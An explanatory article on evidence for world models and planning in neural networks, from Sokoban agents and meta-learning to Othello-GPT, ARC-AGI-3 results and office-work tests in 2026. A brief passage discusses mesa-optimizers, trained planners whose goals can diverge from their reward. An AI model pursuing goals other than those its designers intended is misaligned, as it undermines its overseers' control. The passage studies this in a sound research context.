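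These puzzles were simple and handmade. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used standard difficult levels instead, and their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases. The edits seemed to fail mostly when the new push would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. If they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

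Bush's team also examined the agent after every million steps of early training. The probes became accurate at about the time the agent began to benefit from thinking steps, as one would expect if the plans produce the benefit.

### How a path grows from both ends

The probes revealed a plan but not how the network makes one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the planning procedure to individual weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent future movement. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there.

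The weights between channels form small patterns, or kernels, that extend a path by a square at a time. Suppose that *R*(*x*) is the value of the "right" channel at square *x* in a row, and *D*(*x*) the value of the "down" channel. Leaving out turns, a simplified update is

*R*(*x*) ← *f*( *R*(*x*) + *a* · *R*(*x* − 1) + *b* · *R*(*x* + 1) + *e*(*x*) − *w* · *D*(*x*) )

The term with *a* extends a path forwards from a box, and the term with *b* extends one backwards from a target. The term *e*, which comes from the picture of the board, starts paths near boxes and targets and is negative where a wall blocks the push. The term with *w* makes the two directions compete, and *f* bounds the result.

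Take part of a board with rows A to C and columns 1 to 4. The box is in the top left square, A1, and the target in the bottom right, C4. The agent has room to get behind the box. In an idealised network that extends every path by one square per pass, a plan could grow like this:

| Pass | Push right from | Push down from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A1 | B4 |
| 1 | A1, A2 | A4, B4 |
| 2 | A1, A2, A3 | A4, B4 |

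At the start, the network marks a rightward push next to the box and a downward push into the target. It extends a path from each, and after two passes the paths meet, forming a plan to push the box right three times and down twice. Growing the same path from the box alone would take four passes.

If there is a wall at A3, the agent cannot push right from A2, so the "right" channel gets a negative value there. The backward kernel carries this value to A1, where it weakens the plan to push right. The "down" channel can then become the strongest at A1, and a path can extend down to the bottom row and along it to the target. The same kernels therefore extend good paths and withdraw bad ones.

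Kernels for turning a corner have smaller weights than those for going straight, which biases the network toward straight paths. The network also has separate channels for the near and distant future, so if two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, it can store the later push without disturbing the earlier one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the procedure. Repeatedly erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the team cut the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

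Understanding the kernels also let the team fix a weakness. In 2024, they had adapted the agent to larger boards by replacing its final layers, and it could follow a simple zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 squares wide but not 16, however much computing time it had. In the 2025 work, they multiplied the weights of the path-extending kernels by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained independently.

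### Whether the agent is really planning

The agent solves new puzzles and copes with extra boxes, so it can't have memorised the solutions. When the researchers edited the plan in its memory, the agent changed course even though the picture of the board stayed the same. It therefore can't be reacting only to the current picture, and the probes can't have picked up a mere by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network. The case for planning would be much weaker if random patterns had redirected the agent just as reliably, or if thinking time had helped without improving the plan.

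It is harder to show that the agent compares several courses of action. In 2024, Taufeeque's team concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't generate complete plans, score each one and pick the best. They couldn't find a score for each plan in the agent's memory, and extra thinking time didn't help most on the puzzles where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. The competition between routes that they found in 2025 is a cruder comparison. It depends mainly on which route first connects a box to a target, so shorter routes tend to win even though the path channels don't represent the penalty for each step. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

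The mechanism in the DRC is a set of local rules for moving boxes around a grid. Together, the rules predict where pushes will lead, rule out impossible ones and select a route before the agent moves. This is a narrow form of planning. The simplicity of the rules doesn't count against this, since a planning program written by a person also consists of simple rules. The network's model of the game is narrow too, since Taufeeque and colleagues found only some components of one, such as where a push moves a box and which pushes a wall prevents.

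Training did not have to discover all of this. The network's designers gave it a memory shaped like the board and made it apply the same weights at every position, so it had to learn a rule for moving one square to the right only once. The LSTM without this layout did much worse. Bush's team also found evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC that played a simplified Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

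The results are also relevant to Ngo's guess that a network would find it very hard to learn Monte Carlo tree search by itself. He may be right about tree search, but the DRC learned to plan by a different method that suits its architecture. Working backwards requires a known end point, which Sokoban always marks on the board but a task like writing a good novel doesn't provide.

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also relate the Sokoban agent to AI safety, presenting it as proof that "mesa-optimizers" exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and warned that those goals might differ from the ones its designers rewarded. The agent qualifies only if the competition between routes counts as a form of optimisation. The mismatch between its goals and its reward is harmless here, but it shows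 that a trained planner can choose by a different standard from its reward, even when the two usually agree.

### Learning a new task with frozen weights

A recurrent network can also acquire a procedure for learning. After training on many related tasks, it can learn a new one while its weights stay frozen by storing what it learns in its memory, as the blind agent did with the layout of a new house. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues called this deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). Duan and colleagues developed the same idea that year and called it RL². *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the name refers to one reinforcement learning algorithm producing another.

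The simplest test is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. On each trial, the agent chooses left or right, and each side pays out with its own fixed but unknown probability. The agent has to balance trying both sides against choosing the one that seems better. Its network receives its last action *a* and the resulting reward *r*, and updates its memory by a fixed function *F*:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁)

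An ideal learner that begins with no idea of the probabilities could estimate each one as

(rewards + 1) / (tries + 2)

Here is how its estimates might change over four trials:

| Trial | Choice | Reward? | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | Yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Right | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |

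The ideal learner needs to remember only the number of rewards and failures on each side. A recurrent network can do the same job if its memory holds equivalent information and its fixed weights turn that information into a choice. When a new episode begins, the memory resets and the network learns the new probabilities.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a recurrent network on a series of two-armed bandits and then froze its weights. On new bandits, the network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the problem. It took longer to settle when the arms' payout probabilities were closer together (0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.25 and 0.75).

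The procedure the network learned also depended on its training tasks. In one version of the bandit task, the two probabilities always added up to 1. A single failure on the left then lowers the ideal estimate for the left to 0.33 and raises the estimate for the right to 0.67, even though the network hasn't tried the right. If the probabilities were unrelated, the estimate for the right would stay at 0.50. The network trained on linked probabilities found the better side faster, so it had learned to use the link.

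In another experiment, the probabilities alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network gave recent results more weight in volatile periods, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the network adjusted more slowly, which is good evidence that it used the information to control its own learning. Its learning rate within a task was also orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

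In their 2018 work, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues mainly aimed to explain the brain. They propose that the chemical signal dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then learns quickly through its own activity. If they are right, some of people's ability to learn quickly may come from a similar process. But matching behaviour and neural activity in a handful of experiments doesn't establish that the brain works this way.

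### How close the learned procedure comes to the ideal

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared recurrent networks with the best possible learner, called Bayes-optimal. This learner starts with the true range of tasks and their frequencies, updates its beliefs correctly after each observation, and makes the choices with the highest expected reward. The team used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough that they could calculate the ideal behavior exactly. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the ideal learner. In the examples shown, they did so for 30 steps, although the training sequences had only 20.

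Similar behaviour could come from different procedures, so the team compared the memories. They trained a separate network to translate one learner's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory led to the same output. Translating the recurrent network's memory into the ideal learner's worked well, but the reverse translation often changed the output.

Mikulik and colleagues think the recurrent network stores more information than it needs. An ideal learner predicting coin tosses has the same memory state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. The recurrent network may have a different state for each sequence. Both of its states could then be mapped to the ideal learner's single state, but the reverse mapping would fail because the ideal learner's state doesn't record the order of the tosses.

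A match between memories is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memories that could be translated fairly accurately, probably because a large random network maps almost every history to a different state. The outputs are more informative, because an untrained network hasn't learned to use its record of the past to make good choices.

### Whether learning to learn is bound to happen

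Matthew Botvinick, who worked on the 2018 experiments and was first author of DeepMind's reply to Lake's group, thinks this kind of learning is bound to appear under certain conditions. According to the 2018 paper, it is enough to combine a recurrent network, reinforcement learning that adjusts the network's weights, and a series of related tasks that require the network to keep adapting. If the right answer changes from task to task, no fixed response can earn much reward, so training favours a network that uses its memory to work out which task it faces.

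One objection, raised on the web forum LessWrong, is that the claim covers only families of similar tasks. A network that learns to play new two-armed bandits has not learned how to learn chess. This doesn't contradict Botvinick, since related tasks are one of his conditions, but it limits how far his claim supports the argument about general intelligence. "Bound to happen" is also a little strong. Mikulik and colleagues caution that a network learns the ideal procedure only if its design can represent it and training finds it, and neither is certain for complex tasks.

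The network trained on linked bandits shows how the limit could matter. Suppose an ideal learner for those bandits gets a new machine that pays out 60% of the time on the left and 90% on the right. The learner tries the left side ten times and gets six rewards. It estimates the left at 58% and, because it assumes the two probabilities add up to 100%, the right at 42%. It has no reason to try the right side and may never discover its mistake.

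*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that Bayes-optimal agents "act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known". People often behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. The paper changes the training so that agents also respond to gaps in their knowledge, and reports success on basic decision-making experiments. This change could make an agent more cautious on an unfamiliar task, but the agent would still have to learn the task.

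## Whether today's large models show the same ingredients

Most of the networks and agents described so far learned one game, one kind of picture or one narrow family of tasks. A large language model is a single network that writes programs, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games. If it has a world model and can plan, one system already combines the ingredients, as the third step of the argument requires.

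### What a transformer does differently

Today's leading language models are transformers, a design from 2017. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token in its context (the text currently available to it) and draws on all of them, whereas a recurrent network compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size.

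It does this by attention. From each token's numbers, the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. At position *i*, it compares the query with the key of every token up to that point, and takes a weighted average of the values:

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the queries and keys. Suppose the network has reached "car" in "The boys near the car", and the comparison gives 3 for "boys" and 0 for the other four tokens. The weight on "boys" is then e³/(e³ + 4) = 0.83, and the network can pick up the plural directly. The LSTM that Lakretz's group studied had to hold the plural in one unit until the verb arrived.

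After many layers of this, the transformer outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its first and longest phase of training minimises −log *p*(next token) over an enormous amount of text. That phase uses no reward, and nobody builds in a board, a map or a search procedure.

The number of layers limits how much work the network can do before it writes a token. But every token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use its own text as a scratchpad. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) treats this as a second way of scaling. From 2019 to 2024, developers mainly added data and computing power to training. Reasoning models came next. They write out long chains of thought before they answer, and developers also train them by reinforcement learning.

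A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, as they did in the network that learned new two-armed bandits, so anything the model learns about a new task must be held in its context. Language models add a complication because their training text is full of people explaining physics, drawing up plans and describing search algorithms. A language model's plan may therefore owe a great deal to the people who wrote that text, even if engineers didn't design the model to plan.

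### A board inside a move predictor

The best-known evidence of a world model inside a transformer comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move flips every line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so the disc on a square can change colour many times in a game. The model received only the names of squares, such as "D3", and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

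After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model chose an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries. The team then trained another version without the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings. It did almost as well on the omitted games, so it can't have been looking up memorised sequences.

Li's team trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Probes with a hidden layer misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. The team also edited the activity so that the probe would read a disc as the other colour. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the edited board, even for boards that no real game could reach.

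Simple linear probes had failed, with errors above 20%. In 2023, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Let *m* be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when the product *t* · *m* is +1, and no weighted sum of *t* and *m* can reproduce that product. When Nanda probed for "mine" and "yours" instead, linear probes worked very well. The first linear probes failed only because people had chosen the wrong variable, which is a reason to be cautious about negative results.

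The network's method for working out the board is less impressive. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis on LessWrong, found many units that each apply a rule to a small pattern of squares, and no sign of one general procedure for flipping discs. Bengio's contrast between a few principles and "a huge bag of tricks" may be too sharp, because here a large collection of tricks produces an accurate representation of the board.

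### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The clearest evidence of planning in models that people use comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. They trained a second network to represent the model's activity with a few active features out of millions, each of which tends to have one recognisable meaning. Then they traced which features influenced which others.

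In one test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, so the model had candidate rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, rather than looking for one only at the last word. The second line then ended in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, edits like this produced the inserted word about 70% of the time.

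The whole line changed to suit the new ending, much as the rest of a Sokoban agent's plan changed when researchers edited one part. The model had more than one candidate and worked backwards from the one it used. The experiment doesn't show planning in the strict sense, which would require the model to predict how each candidate would turn out and compare the results. Lindsey's team also reported that their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. And the separation into single-meaning features comes partly from the second network, which is trained to use few features at a time.

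*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines how common such planning is in Qwen-3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one simple test, a model has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun that follows. The models that succeeded had features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", and these features caused them to write "an". The ability grew with model size. With couplets, the models often represented a rhyme early, but even the largest seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. So not every transformer learns the planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though a believer in scaling would predict the trend with size.

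### Street maps and orbits

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained to predict can learn to represent the true state of a small world. But in two studies led by Harvard computer scientist Keyon Vafa, networks predicted almost perfectly without learning such a representation.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time. A probe could identify the current junction from their internal states with over 90% accuracy. By the standards of most studies, these results would show that the networks had a world model.

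The team's stricter test compares pairs of partial taxi routes that reach the same junction by different streets and have the same destination. Both taxis can take the same onward routes, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations for each. The network trained on shortest routes did so for only about 10% of pairs. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its answers, they found streets that don't exist, some of them crossing over others like flyovers.

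The faulty map made little difference until the network had to take detours. When the team forced a detour at 1% of turns, the share of trips the network completed validly fell from almost all to roughly two thirds. A network trained on random drives through the city was much less affected, and it passed the pairs test about half the time. Training only on perfect routes gives a network no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. MuZero's model had a similar weakness, as it was accurate mainly for actions the agent already tended to take.

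The second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), used planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their next positions extremely well. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

If the network had learned this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to output the forces. But it predicted them poorly, even for the kinds of orbits it had been trained on. The team then used an algorithm to search for the formula that best fit the network's forces. The algorithm found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none had any physical meaning.

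Predicting positions doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton was born. But Newton's laws, unlike Kepler's, can also be used to work out how to get a rocket to the Moon. The network had learned regularities that served its training task but little that it could reuse for a related one.

Both studies used networks trained on one kind of data, and neither network had to pursue goals of its own, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to them. A leading model of 2026 can write down Newton's law and program a simulation with it, but Vafa's results still show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a true model of the world. To judge whether a large model has one, we have to observe how it behaves in new surroundings.

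### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this. It consists of 135 small games that the foundation's own studio made by hand. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The player receives no instructions and isn't told the aim.

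The foundation divides the task into four abilities:

- exploration, since the player has to act to find anything out;
- modelling, or turning observations into something that predicts what will happen next;
- goal-setting, or working out what would count as winning;
- planning and execution, including changing course when a plan fails.

The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and assume only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. This is close to the infant knowledge on Lake's list of ingredients. To check that two games differed, the developers asked whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Each game has at least six levels, and the later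 ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. Random play for a million steps must not beat any level after the first.

The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs the first time they play a game. Thinking does not count as a move, but a player who tries everything scores poorly. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of the games.

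### Correct observations in a false model

In March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and examines 160 recorded games to find out why the scores were so low.

The most common failure was a "true local effect, false world model". In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move, and had observed another key pouring the paint by its sixth. It never combined these two findings, and it scored zero.

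The models also mistook the games for ones from their training data, including Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules from the wrong game. Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but it still won the first level in 37 moves because that level didn't require the real rule. The second level did require it, which meant pushing and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 kept using a version of its old theory until the end.

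The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea among many others but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirror images, it described the mirror effect correctly, then went back to raising Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possibilities.

This is similar to what Vafa found in the taxi routes. The models had many correct facts about what happened after particular actions, but the facts didn't form a consistent picture they could use to plan. However, GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so the analysis of its thinking comes from a separate run in which it was asked to describe its ideas.

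### GPT-6 Astra

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose between July and September. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on July 9 and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on July 24. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features. With the second setup and its highest level of reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

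Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games.

The notes Astra kept during play are the best evidence of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. One note records that the player is at position (24, 20) on turn 5, carrying nothing and facing west. Another lists the coordinates to click to operate each part of a machine. A third gives a sequence of changes: extend one part to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. These notes describe the current state, the effects of actions and a plan, and people can read them without a probe.

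The PRO-LONG setup, which an outside team developed, also let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what it observed. MuZero's programmers had to write its search procedure, but Astra wrote its own planners for games it had never seen. It could do this because its training had included a lot of human code. Richard Ngo's doubt about whether a network would learn tree search by itself matters less for a model that can write a search program.

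### Why the setup matters so much

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from memory. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before each move. In the standard setup, that reasoning disappears afterwards, and the model carries forward only the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's other setup, the provider adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, it summarises the older parts, which is known as compaction. Astra's scores at each level of reasoning show the effect:

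| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra had access to its earlier reasoning, it scored above 96% however little it was set to think. Without that access, extra thinking raised its score a great deal, probably because the model had to work things out again at every move or write better notes. The score with no reasoning is an exception that ARC Prize doesn't explain. On games that both setups solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

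OpenAI had made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model solved all six levels of cd82, the game with the paint, after the company switched on retained reasoning and compaction. No leading model had got past the first level with the official setup. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings makes the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups, but still thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard one.

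The adapter's score seems the better guide to whether models have these ingredients. The people in the human test remembered what they had been thinking a moment before, and a test that took this away from them would mostly measure their note-taking. Some of the failures in spring may therefore have come from lost reasoning. Memory can't explain all of the progress, though, because scores with the standard setup rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in two months.

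By November 20, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The foundation published its results for the year on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard setup, at 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

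Smaller systems can also do well if people organise their memory for them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the foundation's competition that runs an open Chinese model on one graphics card with no internet access. The agent tests a guess with a few moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files for later use. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder credits many design choices, including the routine of testing and recording. Because people designed that routine, the result is weaker evidence than Astra's shorthand that such habits arise unplanned.

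### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, because the games are small and closed. The same action in the same state always has the same result and every level has a definite solution, which is seldom true of the real world.

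Games with more chance and longer-lasting consequences still separate the best models from the best people. In the card game Slay the Spire, where the player builds a deck over a long run, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win about 85%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data includes a lot about it, but Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out only this year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this setting is easier than the original's hardest, and that top players win about 95% of runs on it.

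The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. One of Google's models used those tests' colour code without being told it. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Developers could do the same with small puzzle games, and making each private game unique doesn't fully prevent this. If they did, Astra's score would show that it can learn new games of a familiar kind, like the network that learned new bandits, but would be weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar kinds of task.

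The earlier tests offer some support for this worry. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles ask for the rule that turns one grid into another, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, the smaller model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests. The setup may account for part of the gap, but a model can evidently be very good at finding a rule in examples it is given and poor at gathering the examples itself.

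### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers evidence from far outside games. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions, ζ(*s*) is zero only when the real part of *s* is ½. Its truth tightly constrains how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it, so Claude can't have copied the answer from its training text.

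The organisers of ARC Prize think this proof drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Whether Claude showed those abilities depends on what Alpöge contributed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took up that question in November, and it remains in dispute. The correctness of the proof doesn't settle it. If Alpöge chose the approach and Claude carried it out, the case resembles Dreamer 4, which could mine iron in an unfamiliar landscape but followed a list of tasks that people had written. If Claude found the approach, it planned much further ahead than in any of the games.

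Mathematics suits these models unusually well. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in April that reasoning models can automate a field when their training covers its knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. Success in mathematics does not necessarily carry over to other tasks. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines, but with the standard setup it could not finish a game about dipping a container in paint.

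### Office work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. No program can check the answers to these tasks. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

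The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. The models did best on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples.

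In one of the errors, Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, without recognizing that its own setting had caused them. Astra had written a program to check its predictions in a maze game, where a wrong theory soon led to a result that visibly contradicted it. The experiment gave no such sign that Astra had made a mistake.

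Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, also has the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

The two tests set different human standards. ARC Prize compared the models with members of the public it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. Epoch compared them with people it had hired for the job, and many members of the public would also fail its test, which is small and comes from a single employer. Epoch's standard is within reach for some tasks. It removed basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

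## Whether the ingredients add up to general intelligence

GPT-6.2 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions, but its office work still falls short of what Epoch expects from an employee. People who accept both facts can still disagree about whether the model is generally intelligent, because they define the term differently.

### Three ways to measure intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each agent π a score:

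Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit description and a complex one with a 10-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores

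0.9/8 + 0/1,024 = 0.113

An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores

0.5/8 + 1/1,024 = 0.063

So the agent that is useless in the complex environment comes out well ahead.

Nobody can calculate real scores, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. The formula still affects how to interpret the evidence. A single agent has to face every environment, so the 57 networks that DeepMind trained for Atari with MuZero count as 57 narrow agents. MuZero's training procedure would score higher if it counted as the agent, because it can learn each game from scratch, though it would get little reward while learning. Office work takes a very long program to describe, so success at it adds almost nothing to the score, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how a system would cope in the real world.

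François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy almost any skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and skill levels, his measure is the average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

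A task's difficulty is how far it goes beyond what the system's training covered. If two systems reach the same skill on a task, each one's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. On a task of difficulty 0.8, a system with a sum of 0.8 scores 1, and a system with a sum of 8 scores 0.1. MuZero's ten years of play per game greatly lower its score. A language model's score on a new game depends on how much of its training covered similar games, and outsiders usually can't find that out.

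Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their standard from people. They count an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by finding which test results tend to go together. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points:

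| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

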